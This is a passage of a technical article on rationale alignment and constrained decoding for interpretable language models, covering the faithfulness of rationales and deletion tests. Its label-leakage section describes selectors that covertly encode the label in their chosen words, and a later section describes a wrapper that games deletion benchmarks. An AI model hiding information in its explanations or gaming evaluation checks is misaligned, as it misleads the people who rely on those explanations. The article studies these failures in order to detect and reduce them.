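# Rationale alignment and constrained decoding as partial structure for interpretable language models

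## What partial structure means and how it is judged

Rationale alignment and constrained decoding are two families of methods that make a language model easier to inspect without rebuilding it. A language model is a program that continues a text by computing a probability for each possible next word. This takes a very large number of additions and multiplications, and the intermediate numbers don't have labels that a person can read. Rationale alignment trains the model to give reasons for its answers that match evidence people have marked in the input. Constrained decoding blocks any output that breaks a stated rule, such as one requiring the answer to be "positive" or "negative".

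Rationale alignment adds structure to a model's stated reasons, and constrained decoding adds it to the model's output. The structure is partial because the network that computes them is still an ordinary transformer, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes as the standard architecture for large language models.

### From a text to the next token

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in a fixed vocabulary. Heintz (2026), in a university lecture, gives the example "and thanks for all the", where the next word is "fish" with probability 0.70, "memories" with 0.10 and "support" with 0.05, and other words share the rest. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

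Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the calculation in roughly these steps:

1. Each token in the text gets a vector, which is a list of numbers that the model learned for it in training.
2. At each position, an attention block computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, and adds a weighted mix of their vectors to the vector already there. The vector for "superb" can pick up information about "acting" in this way.
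3. A feedforward block transforms the vector at each position on its own, and adds the result.
4. The next layer repeats steps 2 and 3 with different learned weights, and so on through all the layers.
5. A final matrix turns the last vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities: it raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. If there were only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 0, their probabilities would be 0.88 and 0.12.

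*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the same thing in two lines, where $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, the two $\Delta$ terms are the additions from attention and feedforward, LN is a rescaling step and $W_U$ is the final matrix:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feedforward}}$$

$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_L))$$

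Training sets all the weights by adjusting them in small steps to raise the probability of the tokens that come next in a large body of text.

A language model can also classify texts by predicting the next word. In sentiment analysis, for example, the model receives a string such as "The sentiment of the sentence … is:" and the next word is the answer (Stanford University course slides, 2025). For the film review "The plot is thin, but the acting is superb", the correct label is positive, and human annotators have marked "the acting is superb" as the evidence. The model gets this review right if it gives "positive" a higher probability than "negative". Many experiments on rationale alignment, including those in *UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022), use a close variant in which a small output layer on top of the transformer scores only the permitted labels.

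### Why the calculation gives no readable reason

An engineer who runs the model can print every number in it. Each block adds its result to the same running vector, so the final score for "positive" is a sum of contributions, one from each block and one from the original token, as Ferrando and colleagues show (ignoring the rescaling step). The difficulty is interpreting these numbers. Learning that a certain attention block in the twelfth layer added 0.4 to the score for "positive" doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the acting mattered.

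The parts do not line up with ideas people would recognise. A single unit in the network often encodes several unrelated features, and *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) treats this problem as one of the main targets of interpretable design. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) attributes the mismatch to the training objective, which rewards only prediction. Training does not push the model to keep "acting" and "plot" separate in its vectors if mixing them predicts equally well. The paper adds that two models with the same accuracy can give contradictory explanations for the same input.

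Attention weights show which earlier words feed into a position, but they are an incomplete guide to how much each word contributes, because a large weight on a very small vector adds little.

### Rationales, faithful and plausible

A rationale is whatever a model, or a tool attached to it, offers as the reason for an answer. A span rationale is a set of words or sentences from the input. A free-text rationale is an explanation in the model's own words, such as "The reviewer dislikes the plot but praises the acting, and the praise carries more weight" for the film review. A chain of thought, in which the model writes intermediate steps before it answers, is also a free-text rationale.

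Chan and colleagues represent a span rationale as a series of ones and zeros. They give each token an importance score, then set the top *k* per cent to one and the rest to zero. A gold rationale, the span that human annotators marked, takes the same form. Without the comma, the review has nine words, and its gold rationale is 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1. If a model's four highest-scoring words are "thin", "but", "acting" and "superb", it agrees with the annotators on two of their four words.

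The value of that agreement depends on the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). A rationale is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. Neither property guarantees the other. Suppose a model has learned from its training data to label a review positive whenever "but" appears in the middle, and so labels the film review correctly. Highlighting "the acting is superb" would give a plausible but unfaithful rationale, while highlighting "but" would give a faithful one that most readers would reject as a reason.

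Jacovi and Goldberg give a legal example of why the difference matters. A judge receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the model's reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation "may be the worst-case scenario" in this situation.

Several rules of measurement follow from the distinction:

- People cannot judge faithfulness by reading a rationale. If they understood the model well enough to do that, they would not need the rationale.
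- Agreement with gold rationales measures plausibility. Gold rationales record what people think the model *should* rely on.
- Better decisions by users do not prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust it, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

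The second rule matters most for rationale alignment, because most versions train the model towards gold rationales. If the model then agrees with the annotators more often, it has learned what the training rewarded, but it takes a separate test to tell whether its answers now depend on the marked words.

Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that any explanation simplifies the model and so loses information, so a critic can always find an input on which it fails. They would rather know how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. Madsen and colleagues give a more exact definition, in which a rationale is faithful, relative to a stated set of changes, if it predicts their effect to within a stated tolerance and if training prepared the model for the altered inputs. Two common scores of this general kind, sufficiency and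 comprehensiveness, compare the answer's probability before and after part of the text is removed. Jacovi and Goldberg note that tests like these assume that each part of the input contributes independently of the others, an assumption they decline to endorse. It is doubtful in the film review, where the word "but" has little sentiment of its own yet changes how much "thin" and "superb" should count.

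### Between post-hoc explanation and full interpretability

Researchers usually divide interpretability methods into post-hoc and intrinsic. Post-hoc methods analyse a finished model with outside tools, for instance by removing words and recording how the output changes. Intrinsic methods build the readable parts into the model itself. Gao and colleagues count a component as intrinsic if it lies on the computation path from input to output, so that changing the component directly changes the output.

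The oldest intrinsic models pass this test easily and pay for it in ability. A generalised additive model computes its prediction as a constant plus one separate function for each input feature:

$$F(x) = f_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i)$$

Anyone can plot each function and see what it contributes. But a model of this form that scored the review word by word would have no term for how "but" joins the two halves. Later versions add terms for pairs of features, which requires considerably more computation.

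Partial structure falls between the camps, and the path test gives different results for different designs. In UNIREX, the model first predicts the label, and an extractor then produces the highlighted span. Editing the span would not change the label, so the span is off the path, although it influenced training. In a select-then-predict design, one component picks a span and a second predicts the label from that span alone. The span is on the path because replacing "the acting is superb" with "The plot is thin" changes the second component's input. Both components remain opaque, however, and Chan and colleagues report that such designs typically do worse at the task than an ordinary model, partly because the predictor never receives the full text.

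A free-text rationale plays no part in computing the answer if the model writes it afterward. If the model writes the rationale first, it computes the answer from text that includes the rationale, so the rationale can influence the answer. Training does not ensure that it does, and Madsen and colleagues classify chain of thought as unfaithful for this reason.

The rule in constrained decoding is also on the path, since changing the rule can change the output. It explains why forbidden answers are absent, but not why the model produced one permitted answer rather than another.

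Passing the path test therefore doesn't guarantee a useful explanation. Attention weights pass it, but Jacovi and Goldberg cite several studies that cast doubt on them as explanations. They advise treating "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs the same checks as any post-hoc method.

By contrast, Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs recently tried to build readable parts into a large model from the start. Their model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters and a concept bottleneck, a layer of named ideas between the transformer and the final scores. The developers first labelled their training text with more than 33,000 concepts. The bottleneck splits the transformer's last vector into a weighted sum of known concepts, a weighted sum of unknown concepts that have no label in advance, and a residual. Each token's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from these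 three parts. Additional training losses push the known concepts to match the labels, the unknown ones to capture what remains, and the two sets to carry different information. The developers report that the bottleneck takes up 4% of the parameters and that the model's average benchmark score is within about 10% of open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. On average, known and unknown concepts together account for 0.876 of the size of the contributions to a score, but this figure does not show how much comes from the labelled concepts alone. The residual is by definition whatever the concepts leave over, so the three parts would add up exactly even if the concepts were poor. Madsen and colleagues do not claim that the whole network is readable, and the layers below the bottleneck are still transformer layers.

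Rationale alignment and constrained decoding ask for much less change:

| Approach | Where the structure enters | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc explanation | Outside the model, after training | The weights and the outputs |
| Rationale alignment | The training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce | Usually the design of the network and the way it picks the next token; the weights change |
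| Constrained decoding | The choice of the next token | The weights and the method of computing the scores |
| Concept bottleneck | The training data, the training loss and the step before the final scores | The general design of the layers below the bottleneck |

### What counts as flexibility, and the two questions

The flexibility of a transformer is what the unmodified model could do. It has three parts that researchers can measure separately.

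**Task accuracy** is the share of test cases that the model gets right. Chan and colleagues observe that a post-hoc tool cannot lower it, because the tool is applied after training. Adding a loss during training can lower it, because the same weights are then also adjusted for a second objective.

**The range of problems the model can solve** is different from its average score on a particular test. Some problems need written intermediate steps, and a rule that leaves no room for those steps may make the model unable to solve them at all.

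**The model's own probability distribution over outputs** can change while accuracy stays the same. Suppose the unmodified model gives the film review a probability of 0.60 for "positive", 0.25 for "mixed" and 0.15 for "negative". A rule that permits only "positive" and "negative" removes "mixed" and rescales the other two to 0.80 and 0.20. The label is still correct, but the probability assigned to "mixed" is lost, and a user who reads 0.80 as the model's confidence will overestimate that confidence.

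We first use the evidence to assess, part by part, how much of this flexibility remains. Accuracy results alone are not enough to determine this.

The second question is whether the resulting rationales are faithful or only plausible. Constrained decoding can require every answer to include a word-for-word quotation from the review. Either "the plot is thin" or "the acting is superb" would meet that requirement, even if the model had used neither to reach its answer. Rationale alignment can teach the model to choose the second quotation. Testing whether the answer depends on that quotation requires changing the evidence or the stated reason and checking whether the answer changes.

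## How models are trained to match human evidence spans

To train a model to highlight evidence such as "the acting is superb", developers need texts in which annotators have marked the evidence, and a loss that decreases as the model's highlights match those marks more closely. Some developers derive the highlights from the attention weights that the transformer already computes. Others add a second network to produce them, or put a filter before the transformer so that it receives only the highlighted words.

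### A loss on the attention weights

Attention regularisation keeps the network as it is and adds a second term to the training loss. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, use a simple form:

$$L = L_{\text{task}}(y, \hat{y}) + L_{\text{attention}}(a, \hat{a})$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, $\hat{y}$ is the model's prediction, $a$ is the gold rationale written as ones and zeros, and $\hat{a}$ is the attention weights in the last layer. The model uses the gold rationale only in training and receives plain text at test time.

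The task loss is the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The loss is 0.22 when that probability is 0.80 and 0.69 when it is 0.50. The attention loss is a binary cross-entropy computed for each word. For a word with attention weight $w$, it is $-\ln w$ if the annotators marked the word and $-\ln(1-w)$ if they did not.

Take a four-word review, "Thin plot, superb acting", with the last two words as the gold rationale. The table gives the cost of each word before and after training has moved the attention:

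| Word | Gold | Attention before | Loss before | Attention after | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin | 0 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| plot | 0 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| superb | 1 | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| acting | 1 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Mean | | | 1.19 | | 0.42 |

This loss cannot reach zero, because both gold words would need an attention weight of 1 and the weights must add up to 1 across the whole text. The best the model can do is 0.5 on each, which gives a mean loss of 0.35. The minimum depends on the rationale, and is 0.62 for the nine-word film review with its four gold words. The loss is still lowest when attention is spread evenly over the gold words, so minimizing it moves attention toward them as intended, but its value is a poor guide to how close the model has come.

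Other versions avoid the floor by changing the target. *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2021) divides the gold mask by its sum, so the target in the four-word case becomes 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, and then sums the squared differences. That loss falls from 0.50 to 0.01 and would be zero for a perfect match. *Detecting and Reducing Bias in a High Stakes Domain* (2019) uses the same target with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. That loss falls from 1.26 to 0.11. Developers also choose how heavily to weight the attention term against the task term, which has a factor of 4 in that paper.

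Minimizing any of these losses does not show what the answer depends on. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) explain in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* that by the time the last layer computes its attention weights, the vector at each position may already hold information from any other word in the text. A high weight at the position of "superb" may therefore reflect information from other words too.

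Suppose the model has learned that reviews which mention a plot are usually positive. The earlier layers can copy this signal from "plot" to all four positions, so that each position adds its attention weight to the score for "positive". Before training on the gold rationale, the last attention block adds 0.40 + 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 1. Afterwards it adds 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.45 + 0.45 = 1. The attention loss has fallen by almost two thirds, but the answer still depends on "plot" because the attention term does not penalize use of that signal.

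*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025) trained BERT, a transformer widely used for classification, to label posts as normal, offensive or hateful. Each attention block in BERT computes several sets of weights in parallel, called heads, and the base version has 144 heads in total. The extra loss applied to only one head, and only for offensive or hateful posts with a gold rationale. Compared with plain BERT, the score for overlap with human spans rose from 0.130 to 0.539. Comprehensiveness, the fall in the answer's probability when the highlighted words are deleted, went from 0.447 to 0.417. The highlights therefore matched human spans much more closely, but the model relied on the highlighted words no more than before. Sufficiency improved from 0.057 to −0.013, meaning that the highlighted words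 alone were now enough to support the answer. This partly supports the paper's claim of greater faithfulness, but the other 143 heads could still carry other information that predicted the label.

### A second network that produces the highlight

*Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019) describes an alternative to taking the highlight from attention, in which the model also predicts whether an annotator would mark each word. Chan and colleagues' UNIREX method uses a learned extractor for this, alongside the task model. The extractor can be a complete second transformer or a small output layer that shares the task model's transformer. It scores every word, and the top *k* per cent become the span rationale.

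The total loss has separate terms for accuracy, faithfulness and plausibility, and each $\alpha$ sets the weight of a term:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha_c L_{\text{comp}} + \alpha_s L_{\text{suff}} + \alpha_p L_{\text{plaus}}$$

The accuracy term $L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual cross-entropy on the full text.

The plausibility term $L_{\text{plaus}}$ compares the extractor's scores with the gold rationale, word by word. These scores do not have to add up to 1, so the extractor can give all four gold words a high score, and the term does not have the floor that limits attention losses. Chan and colleagues call the term binary cross-entropy, but their printed formula contains only the part for gold words. Giving every word the top score would minimise that part. The full form also penalises high scores on unmarked words.

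The two faithfulness terms turn comprehensiveness and sufficiency into something that training can reduce. For comprehensiveness, with $x$ as the text, $r$ as the span and CE as the cross-entropy for the correct label, the loss is:

$$L_{\text{comp}} = \max\big(-m,\; \text{CE}(x) - \text{CE}(x \text{ without } r)\big) + m$$

Suppose the task model gives "positive" a probability of 0.80 on the full film review and 0.50 once "the acting is superb" is removed. The difference in cross-entropy is 0.22 − 0.69 = −0.47. With a margin $m$ of 1, the loss is 0.53. If the probability without the span fell to 0.20, the difference would be −1.39, the margin would cut it off at −1, and the loss would be zero. Without the margin, the model could lower its total loss without limit by giving "positive" an ever lower probability on the shortened text. The sufficiency term works the same way with $\text{CE}(r)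 - \text{CE}(x)$, which rewards the model for predicting well from the span alone. UNIREX computes both terms for several span lengths and averages them.

The meaning of a rationale depends on which network each loss term trains. Choosing the top *k* per cent of words gives training no gradient to follow, because a slight change in a word's score usually leaves the chosen set unchanged. When the extractor and task model are separate networks, the faithfulness terms therefore adjust only the task model, and the plausibility term adjusts only the extractor. The extractor learns to mark what annotators would mark, and the task model learns to depend on the words the extractor marks. UNIREX thus seeks faithfulness by changing the model's behaviour to match the explanation. When the two networks share a transformer, all the terms adjust the shared part.

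*REFER* (Ghasemi Madani and Minervini, 2023) keeps the same kinds of loss and estimates a gradient through the all-or-nothing selection step. It adds random noise to the word scores and records which words are selected. It then shifts the scores by an amount based on how the loss responds to the selection, and records the selected words again. The difference between the two selections serves as the estimated gradient, which lets the extractor learn from the faithfulness terms too. For example, if deleting "the acting is superb" barely affects the answer and deleting "but" affects it strongly, the faithfulness terms push the extractor towards "but", while the plausibility term pushes it back towards the gold words. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini report better combined scores than earlier methods on two datasets.

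Chan and colleagues identify a problem with every method that trains on gold rationales. Annotators mark the evidence for the correct label, but the model may predict a different one. If it wrongly calls the film review negative, its reason might be "The plot is thin", yet the plausibility term still rewards a highlight on "the acting is superb". They reply that the problem is small when the extractor and task model train together, because the task model's predictions come to match the correct labels and the faithfulness terms tie its output to the extractor's span.

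This holds up well for texts the model gets right. It is weaker for the model's mistakes, when users most need to know the real reason for its answer. In the default design, the extractor receives only the text and not the predicted label, so a separate extractor cannot detect that the model has made a mistake. It may well highlight good evidence for the answer the model should have given.

### Letting the predictor read only the span

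Select-then-predict takes a stricter approach: the network that gives the answer never receives the rest of the text. Lei and colleagues introduced the design for neural text classifiers in 2016. As Jain and colleagues describe it, a first network, the generator, computes for each word a probability of keeping it and draws a random mask of ones and zeros. A second network predicts the label from the words that remain. Training minimises the expected prediction error over these random masks, with two penalties that keep the spans readable. In the version that Jain and colleagues use, for a mask $z$ over $L$ words with a length allowance of $d$, the penalties are:

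$$\lambda_1 \max\left(0, \frac{|z|}{L} - d\right) + \lambda_2 \sum_t \frac{|z_t - z_{t-1}|}{L-1}$$

The first penalty applies when the span is longer than allowed, and the second increases with the number of breaks. In the nine-word film review, "the acting is superb" has one break and a contiguity penalty of 1/8. The scattered words "thin", "but", "acting" and "superb" have five breaks and a penalty of 5/8.

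This version does not need gold rationales because it trains on the label alone. But the number of possible masks doubles with every extra word (512 for the film review), so developers have to estimate the expected error from random samples, and the results vary widely between runs. When Jain and colleagues ran the method on a set of film-review sentences from five random starting points, its score ranged from 0.49 to 0.83. *SPECTRA* (Guerreiro and Martins, 2021) replaces the sampling with a deterministic selection step that gradients can pass through, which makes training easier.

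Jain and colleagues take the two networks apart. Their method, FRESH, has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier, the support model, on the full texts.
2. Use that classifier to give every word an importance score, for example from its attention weights.
3. Turn the scores into a span, either the *k* highest-scoring words or the run of *k* consecutive words with the highest total.
4. Train a new classifier, the predictor, on these spans alone, and give it only spans at test time as well.

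Developers can also train a separate extractor to carry out step 3. This is where they can use gold rationales, because the extractor can learn from human marks as well as from the support model's scores.

FRESH guarantees that only the words in the span contributed to the predictor's answer. *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) calls this property of select-then-predict "certification of exclusion". If someone changes "thin" to "brilliant" and the extractor still picks "the acting is superb", the predictor receives the same input and must give the same probabilities. The guarantee holds even if the importance scores in step 2 are not faithful, because those scores describe the support model and the guarantee is about the predictor.

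The guarantee applies only while the selection stays the same. Changing "thin" may change which words the extractor picks, which can change the answer. Jain and colleagues also acknowledge that their method cannot show why it selected a particular span or how the predictor gets from the span to the label. Nor can it identify which words inside the span mattered.

### When the choice of words gives away the label

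A serious objection is that the selector, which reads the whole text, could work out the label itself and encode it in the words it selects. For instance, it might select "The" from every positive review and "is" from every negative one. The predictor would learn the code and score well. Only the selected word would contribute to the predictor's answer, but the rationale would not explain why the review was positive or negative.

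The code could take many forms. In later work on what they call Trojan explanations, Jacovi and Goldberg mention the position of the selected words, their number, and arbitrary pairings such as full stops for one label and commas for the other. Liu and colleagues show a self-described cherry-picked example in which a model correctly labelled a beer review as negative after selecting a single hyphen. They suggest that this can start when the selector happens to pick hyphens from negative reviews early in training. The predictor would learn the association, and the selector would then be rewarded for picking more hyphens.

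In a master's thesis at TU Delft, *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models*, Holvoet (2025) tested whether this happens. The models had to decide whether a document supports or refutes a claim, which is impossible without knowing the claim. A classifier trained on the documents alone reached an accuracy of only 0.56. Holvoet then trained select-then-predict models with a penalty for every word they selected from the claim. The best of these models selected no words from the claim but still reached 0.80 when they kept 10% of the text and 0.78 when they kept 20%. The predictor saw only words from the document, so information about the claim must have reached it through the choice of those words. One such selection consisted mostly of "papua", "guinea" and "indonesia", repeated.

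The penalty made this behaviour more likely, but the behaviour also appeared without the penalty. Models trained in the ordinary way selected between 2% and 94% of the claim, depending on the random starting point. Some that selected only 2% to 4% reached test accuracies of 0.75 to 0.77. Holvoet looked for the code in the selected words but could not find it.

To measure the problem, the thesis compares two predictors on the same spans. One trained together with the selector. The other trained separately on full texts, so it had no chance to learn a private code. The degree of unfaithfulness is the gap in their accuracy:

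$$u = \text{accuracy of the joint predictor} - \text{accuracy of the separate predictor}$$

For the best models that avoided the claim, this difference was 0.82 − 0.49 = 0.33 on the validation data. It is weaker evidence than the accuracy without the claim, since a classifier trained only on full texts may also do badly on fragments just because they differ from its training data.

Both replies to the objection use such an outside predictor during training. Liu and colleagues train a predictor on full texts, then freeze its weights. While the selector learns, this frozen predictor must also be able to classify the selected span, so the selector no longer benefits from choosing a lone hyphen. Earlier remedies also used extra networks, but trained them alongside the selector, so they could learn the same code. Liu and colleagues report that agreement with human spans improves by up to 8.6%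 over earlier methods. Because this agreement measures plausibility, it doesn't show how much more faithful the spans became.

Holvoet adds an "unfaithfulness loss", the mean squared difference between the outputs of the joint predictor and a frozen full-text predictor on the same span. Average unfaithfulness fell from 0.21 to 0.08 for spans of 10% and from 0.11 to 0.03 for spans of 20%, with little change in accuracy. Some improvement is unsurprising, because the loss targets almost the same quantity as the unfaithfulness measure. A more telling result is that the models now selected between 60% and 98% of the claim, although the loss does not explicitly reward this. The gains were less consistent on a second, harder dataset.

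A frozen predictor can block only a code that it cannot decode. Suppose the selector infers from the whole film review that the label is positive, then picks "superb" because it is the most positive word available. Any predictor would classify that span as positive, so the selector passes both checks. But the selector decided on the label before it chose the span, and the span does not show what that decision was based on.

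FRESH is less prone to private codes because its predictor sends no feedback to the extractor, so the two cannot develop a code together. But its support model also reads the full text and learns to predict the label. If that model gives "superb" a high score when it leans towards a positive label and "thin" a high score when it leans towards a negative one, the predictor mostly repeats the support model's prediction.

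### One model that masks its own input

In *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2024) list six faults of select-then-predict: unstable sampling, a single span for all labels, networks that keep each other stuck in a poor early solution, label signalling, spans unlike those of human annotators, and lower accuracy. They try to avoid these problems by never training the classifier on its own rationales. Instead, a single transformer reads the full text and, in one pass, produces a probability for each label and, also for each label, a mask that gives every word a value between 0 and 1.

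The classification part trains on the unaltered text in the usual way. To train the masks, the method builds two altered versions of the text for the correct label $c$, where $b$ is a blank vector that carries no information:

$$x^c = m^c x + (1-m^c)\,b \qquad\qquad \bar{x}^c = (1-m^c)\,x + m^c\, b$$

A mask value of 0.9 on "superb" keeps 90% of that word's vector in the first version and 10% in the second. Because mask values are continuous, gradients can pass through the mask without sampling. The method runs both versions through the same model. The loss is low if the first version leads to the correct label and the second gives that label only a small probability. The classifier's weights stay fixed in this second pass, so that only the masks improve and the classifier doesn't learn to use information encoded in them.

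The model also smooths its masks. It gives each word $i$ a weight $w_i$ and a width $\sigma_i$, and the word adds $w_i \exp(-d^2/\sigma_i)$ to the mask score of a word $d$ places away. If "superb" has a weight of 3 and a width of 4, it adds 2.3 to the score of the word next to it and 0.3 to that of a word three places away. An extra loss favours large widths, and the masks end up covering whole phrases, as human spans usually do.

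The method uses no gold rationales, yet Brinner and Zarrieß report closer agreement with human spans than earlier methods achieved. The smoothing rule is probably part of the reason, but covering whole phrases makes a mask more plausible without making it more faithful. Having a mask for each label does help with the difficulty in UNIREX, however. If the model wrongly calls the film review negative, a user can look at the mask for "negative", which may well point to the thin plot.

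Because the classifier reads the whole text, there is no longer a guarantee that words outside the rationale had no effect on its prediction. Brinner and Zarrieß claim high faithfulness because the masks are trained on the classifier's own responses, but those are responses to partially masked texts, which the classifier was never trained on. The method therefore falls short of the definition by Madsen and colleagues, which requires that the model be trained to handle the altered inputs. Brinner and Zarrieß also expect no loss of accuracy, but this needs testing too, because the same transformer produces the masks and the labels, and training the masks changes weights that the classifier uses.

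### What each design does to the transformer

The designs differ in how much of the text still reaches the network that gives the answer, and in what follows from the design alone, before any test:

| Design | Network that gives the answer | Text it receives | What the design guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention regularisation | The original transformer with different weights | All of it | Nothing about what the answer depends on |
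| UNIREX and REFER | A transformer accompanied by an extractor | All of it | Nothing, though training pushes the answer to depend on the span |
| Select-then-predict | A transformer behind a selector | Only the span | Unselected words have no effect as long as the selection stays the same |
| Brinner and Zarrieß's single model | A transformer with extra outputs for the masks | All of it | Nothing, though the masks learn from the classifier's own responses |

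Attention regularisation and UNIREX leave the architecture of the answering network unchanged, so any cost in flexibility comes from its new weights.

Select-then-predict hides most of the text from the predictor, which received between 10% and 30% of each text in the main experiments of Jain and colleagues. A span of that length can show that a reviewer praised the acting, but it cannot show that the review never mentions the music. A predictor that reliably detected that a topic was missing would have to be inferring this from which words the selector chose.

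## Tests that delete text and ask readers

Only select-then-predict guarantees which words the answer depends on, and even that guarantee has limits. For the other designs, researchers have to test the trained model, usually by deleting part of the text and recording how much the answer's probability changes. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) gave this test its standard form. It is a benchmark of seven datasets with labels and gold rationales. The texts range from sentence pairs of about 16 tokens to medical articles of nearly 5,000.

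### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that a model gives to its own answer $j$ on the full text $x$, and let $r$ be the rationale. The two scores are:

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

A sufficiency near zero means that the rationale was enough, and a large comprehensiveness suggests that the model needed it. These figures for the film review are invented:

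| Text the model receives | Probability of "positive" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The plot is thin, but the acting is superb | 0.80 | |
| the acting is superb | 0.85 | Sufficiency: 0.80 − 0.85 = −0.05 |
| The plot is thin, but | 0.30 | Comprehensiveness: 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 |

Both scores support the highlight. Sufficiency is slightly negative because the shortened text omits the remark about the thin plot, which counted against "positive".

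Length affects both scores. A highlight that covers the whole review gets a perfect sufficiency score of zero but explains nothing. DeYoung and colleagues therefore compare methods at fixed lengths. If a method gives every word an importance score, they keep or delete the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the words and average the results. They also score random highlights for comparison, because typical scores vary from model to model.

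The table compares three methods applied to one BERT-based classifier on ERASER's film reviews. The first uses attention weights, and the second uses gradients, which measure how strongly a small change in a word's vector would change the output. The third, LIME, runs the model on many altered copies of a text and fits a simpler model to the results. The last column gives agreement with gold rationales, which is higher when a method ranks the words annotators marked above the others.

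| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Agreement with gold rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.417 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.385 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.280 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.259 |

LIME did best on both deletion tests but agreed with the annotators little more than random highlights did. Attention agreed with them most but had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three. Since the classifier was the same throughout, this is good evidence that plausibility and faithfulness can differ in practice. However, the tests favor LIME because it builds its scores by altering the text, as the tests do.

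### Why a poor score is hard to interpret

Nobody has an independent record of the model's reasoning to check a rationale against. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) explains that deletion tests instead rely on the principle that changing an important feature should have a large effect on the prediction.

That principle fails when a text contains the same evidence twice. Suppose the review also included "I loved every minute". Deleting "the acting is superb" might then lower the probability of "positive" only from 0.80 to 0.75. The comprehensiveness would be 0.05, so the praise for the acting would seem hardly to matter, even though the model used both phrases.

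More generally, deletion produces text unlike anything in the training data. "The plot is thin, but" stops in the middle of a sentence, and a highlight of scattered words can leave "thin but acting superb". If the probability of "positive" falls from 0.80 on the full text to 0.55 on such a fragment, sufficiency is 0.25 whether the rationale lacks something the model uses or the model handles fragments badly. Comprehensiveness has the opposite problem, because deleting the rationale can leave odd text that causes a large fall and makes a poor rationale look necessary.

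Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021) show in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions* that a model can handle fragments badly. They gave GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, the single word "the", marked as coming from later in a text with all the earlier words missing. The model's top prediction for the next word was "the" again. They also trained a small model to read 17 random binary digits and report whether zeros or ones were more common. Given only a few digits, it should have been unsure, but ordinary training did not teach it to lower its confidence.

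Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that, for a given trained model, removing the words caused the output to change. They reject the usual form of the objection, which is that nobody can tell whether missing information or unfamiliar input caused the drop. A model trained on fragments would be a different model and might respond differently.

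Hase and colleagues object that a model's output on unfamiliar input depends heavily on its random starting weights and training settings, whereas people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its data. They imagine a classifier that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. A researcher tests it by replacing each word with a mask token that was not in its training data. Every importance score depends on the classifier's output for that token, so two copies with different random starting weights could produce different explanations for the same word, even if they had learned the same thing about it.

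This argument is stronger than the usual objection because it starts from the premise that deletion has a real effect on the model. The dispute is over whether users can learn anything about ordinary texts from that effect.

Developers can also raise deletion scores by making a model treat shortened texts differently from full ones. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a wrapper that detects shortened texts and changes the model's output only for them. On a dataset of medical trial reports, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of random highlights from 0.05 to 0.65 while the task score stayed at 58.2. This weakens the case for UNIREX and REFER, whose training losses contain nearly the same two quantities that deletion tests measure. A good deletion score after such training may show that the model has learned how to respond to deletion, but little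 about how it reads full texts.

### Proposed repairs

One group of repairs changes how the test removes words. A researcher can cut a word out, replace its vector with zeros, put a mask token in its place, average the predictions over plausible substitutes, or block attention to the word. Hase and colleagues compared these five options and found that some make the input less unfamiliar to the model than others do, but none helps as much as retraining the model.

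"Soft" versions of the two scores remove only part of each word. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) gives the rule, in which $x$ is the word's vector, $s$ is its importance score between 0 and 1, and each entry of $e$ is randomly 1 or 0:

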